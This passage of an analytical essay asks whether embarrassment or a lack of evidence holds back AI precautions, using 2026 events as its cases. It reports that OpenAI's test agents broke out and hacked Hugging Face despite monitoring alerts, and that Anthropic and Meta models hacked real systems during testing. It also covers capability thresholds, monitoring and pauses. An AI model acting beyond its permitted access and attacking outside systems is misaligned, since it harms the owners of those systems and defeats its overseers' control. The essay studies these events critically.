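OpenAI's own staff had received earlier warnings. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. The staff on call investigated, found agents behaving in ways they shouldn't, and decided the test did not need to stop. Another team had noticed some of the same behaviour about a month earlier.

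This case is unusually close to a real fire alarm. Responding to alerts was the on-call staff's job, so they had about as much permission to act as an employee can have. They seem to have looked at the evidence and underestimated how serious it was. The company was also not running its monitoring on the model that caused most of the damage because it had underestimated what that model could do, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Underestimating the danger explains both failures, as the evidence view would suggest.

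Some caution is needed because warnings always look clearer afterwards. An employee who interrupts an expensive test may also expect colleagues to be annoyed, and that worry is unlikely to appear in a company report. But the published account contains no sign of embarrassment.

The Straits Times reported on 8 August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some work on Astra, its next major model (*OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*). Ten days later, Constantin reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and had put its largest training run on hold. It had also introduced a new form of monitoring, which needs about 20% more computing power, and required it for training its most capable models.

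*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) and *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) both presented the slowdown as following the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named both the break-in and separate early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The two became known within a few weeks of each other, so we can't tell how much work the company would have paused for either one alone.

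The order of events can at least rule out some causes. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, after the pauses had begun, so the subpoena can't have caused them. OpenAI may still have expected an investigation.

Within weeks of the break-in, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The permission view can explain this, since admitting to such an accident is less embarrassing once a rival has done so. So can the evidence view, since the news from OpenAI gave both companies a good reason to search their own records. To decide between the two views, we would need to know whether the companies had found the problems before OpenAI spoke up.

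Three later responses involved courts, the government or a rival company.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Much of the information about the break-in had been public since August. A lawsuit makes carelessness more expensive, though it doesn't reduce the embarrassment of being careful. In the extended rule for leaving, it raises *r*, the reasons to act that are unrelated to the danger.

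On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company knows that its rivals have publicly made the same promises and face the same deadlines. The accord therefore creates something close to common knowledge of what the companies will do, though none of the deadlines requires them to slow down.

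The third response came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic acted without a new alarm, as Grace would expect of people whose concern has been building. However, smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

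| Response | New facts | New publicity | Legal duty | Other incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August | The break-in and early tests of Astra | Weeks of news coverage | No known order to pause | Avoiding another accident and lawsuits |
| White House accord | No single new fact | Public promises by rivals | Voluntary | Good relations with the government, and similar demands on rivals |
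| California's lawsuit | Mostly public since August | Allegations made in court | A court could impose one | Carelessness becomes more expensive |
| Anthropic's delay | No incident, according to Amodei | A public announcement | No known order to delay | A careful reputation, set against lost time |

Most of these responses had several possible causes, and almost any of them could have happened without a change in what people found embarrassing. The warning shot did not necessarily cause everything that happened after July. The accord was a presidential initiative that covered six companies, and Amodei's stated reasons would have applied even without the break-in.

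### Alarms built on purpose

Grace had suggested that people build alarms for AI, and in 2023 Aaronson proposed a way to do it. He wanted people to name their "fire alarms" in advance and say how companies and governments should respond to each. His list included a hacker exploiting security flaws that a chatbot helped find, a child dying because the parents followed a chatbot's bad medical advice, and a chatbot helping a terrorist make weapons.

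Aaronson saw three uses for such a list. People would have a plan if one of the listed events happened. Forecasters would have something definite to predict, and if they projected from the trend that the next model would cross a line, there would be a clear case for delaying it. Testers would know what to look for before a release.

Agreeing on a line in advance could help whether alarms give permission or evidence. Someone who stops a project because it has crossed an agreed line is following a rule, and doesn't have to look frightened. People also find it harder to decide afterwards that the task was easier than they had thought, because they have already written down what the achievement would mean.

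Two of Aaronson's earlier alarms, the first use of chatbots to cheat at school and the first suicide of a depressed person after talking to one, had already gone off without stopping anything. One reader recalled that people had expected the first death caused by a self-driving car to end the project, and said that nobody cared any more. Another rewrote the list with the internet in place of chatbots, which made the alarms look like ordinary drawbacks of a useful technology. Aaronson had asked his readers what the responses should be without proposing any himself, and people easily get used to an alarm that has no agreed response.

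OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, comes closer to what he wanted. It sets levels of dangerous ability at which stronger precautions are required, the highest being "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

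| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said that Astra might be Critical, and slowed its release |
| 18 August | Said that it was rewriting the framework |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and said it would release it soon |
| 3 September | Dated the system card, its safety report on the model |
| Late September | Decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra |
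| November | Released a later successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |

The threshold clearly had some effect. OpenAI slowed down when it had only early evidence. The company then limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop the model from taking unauthorised actions. Without a threshold, somebody would have had to argue for each of these precautions from scratch.

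But crossing the line did not lead to anything like an evacuation. Twenty-five days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI confirmed that it was and announced that a release was coming soon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated two days later. This is consistent with a rule that allows a release once safeguards are in place. Whether the response was good depends on how well the safeguards work, which OpenAI mostly judged itself.

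OpenAI also began rewriting the framework just as a model was reaching the highest level in it. The company said that a document written mostly in 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building, which is plausible. Yet a company that revises its rules during the emergency loses much of the benefit of having written them beforehand, even if the new rules are stricter. The 2025 version already allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards, so its response to a warning could be weaker if competitors ignored the danger.

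The precautions also produce false alarms. Fried reports that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse and slow, pause or stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity. Some users will have to review the flagged action themselves. People who often have to do this needlessly may stop reading the warnings, like the students who learned to stay in their rooms.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of restraint, because OpenAI held back the whole model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traces the decision to worries raised by the company's own researchers. Grace thinks caution normally works this way, with worried people speaking up and others listening. But the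 news came just before the White House accord, when OpenAI had good reason to look careful, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale about two months later.

An office fire alarm works well partly because the people whose work it interrupts don't get to decide whether it counts. AI thresholds could work more like this if the outside auditors that the companies promised to hire can decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, and if someone has the power to enforce the response.

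### Free to talk, slow to act

By late 2026, leaders of AI laboratories were openly predicting AGI within a few years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly expected it in two or three years, and his co-founder Shane Legg saw a more than 50% chance of minimal AGI before 2028. So the first part of Yudkowsky's prediction looks wrong, at least within the industry.

Defenders of the permission view can object that these forecasts are a poor test. When Yudkowsky wrote his essay, calling AGI imminent was usually a warning. When the head of an AI company says it today, investors may hear good news, and nobody looks timid for promising a powerful product. This objection is fair about the forecasts, but it doesn't explain why some of the same leaders signed a statement about extinction, or why senior staff now publicly give their own high estimates of the risk.

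The second part of the prediction has held up better, since large-scale restraint has not followed. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and each affected a single company. Critics of the permission view can reasonably say that embarrassment was never the main obstacle, because people now talk freely about the danger and the companies are still building AI.

A simple calculation shows why a company might keep going without embarrassment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 100. If one company stops alone, its rivals carry on and the chance falls only to 18%, which reduces the expected loss by 2. If all the companies stop, the chance falls to 5%, which reduces the expected loss by 15. Suppose also that a company loses 10 if it stops alone and gives up its lead, but 5 if everyone stops together. Stopping then makes sense for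 a company only if the others stop too.

| | Benefit of stopping | Cost of stopping | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 2 | 10 | No |
| All companies together | 15 | 5 | Yes |

The social cost in both rows is zero, so making the company's worry respectable would change nothing.

Defenders of the permission view answer, with good reason, that people who have permission to talk about a danger may still lack permission to act on it. A chief executive who calls AI dangerous in an interview can be praised for honesty, but one who paused the company's largest project for two years might look hysterical to investors. Yudkowsky had mentioned acting as well as talking, so defenders did not invent the distinction afterwards as an excuse.

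Public protest would be a way to test this, because anyone can join and other people can see it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march in San Francisco in March 2026 against the race to build more powerful AI. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Yet a recent NBC News poll had found that American voters' opinion of AI was, on balance, even worse than their opinion of ICE, the unpopular immigration enforcement agency. Fear of looking foolish could explain why so few of the many people who dislike AI march.

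But the same article mentions a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. People had little reason to hide their fears from a pollster, so most were probably more concerned about problems such as jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. The AI safety community had also avoided public campaigning for years, so few people had ever been asked to march. John Sherman, who runs an organisation that tries to change this, thinks the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference". People who believe a protest is useless will stay at home, however worried they are and however respectable protesting becomes.

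The distinction between talking and acting also makes the permission view harder to test. If every action needs its own permission, defenders of the view can explain any failure to act by saying that people didn't yet have permission for it. They would need to say in advance which actions embarrassment prevents.

If embarrassment is the main obstacle to precaution, companies should tend to avoid measures that require little sacrifice but look fearful, and be readier to adopt ones that require more but are easy to present as ordinary business. In 2026 they mostly did the opposite. They announced short delays, safety teams and audits, and publicly described their own products as dangerous, all of which made them look worried and required fairly little sacrifice. None is known to have given up a year of progress, although a company could blame a long delay on technical problems and avoid looking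 frightened.

The comparison is rough because outsiders can't see precautions that companies keep quiet, and a public show of caution can be good for business. It still suggests that by 2026 the cost of slowing down deterred companies from taking precautions more than the fear of looking foolish did. It is much weaker evidence about the years before 2023, when a roomful of reporters could still laugh at a question about extinction.
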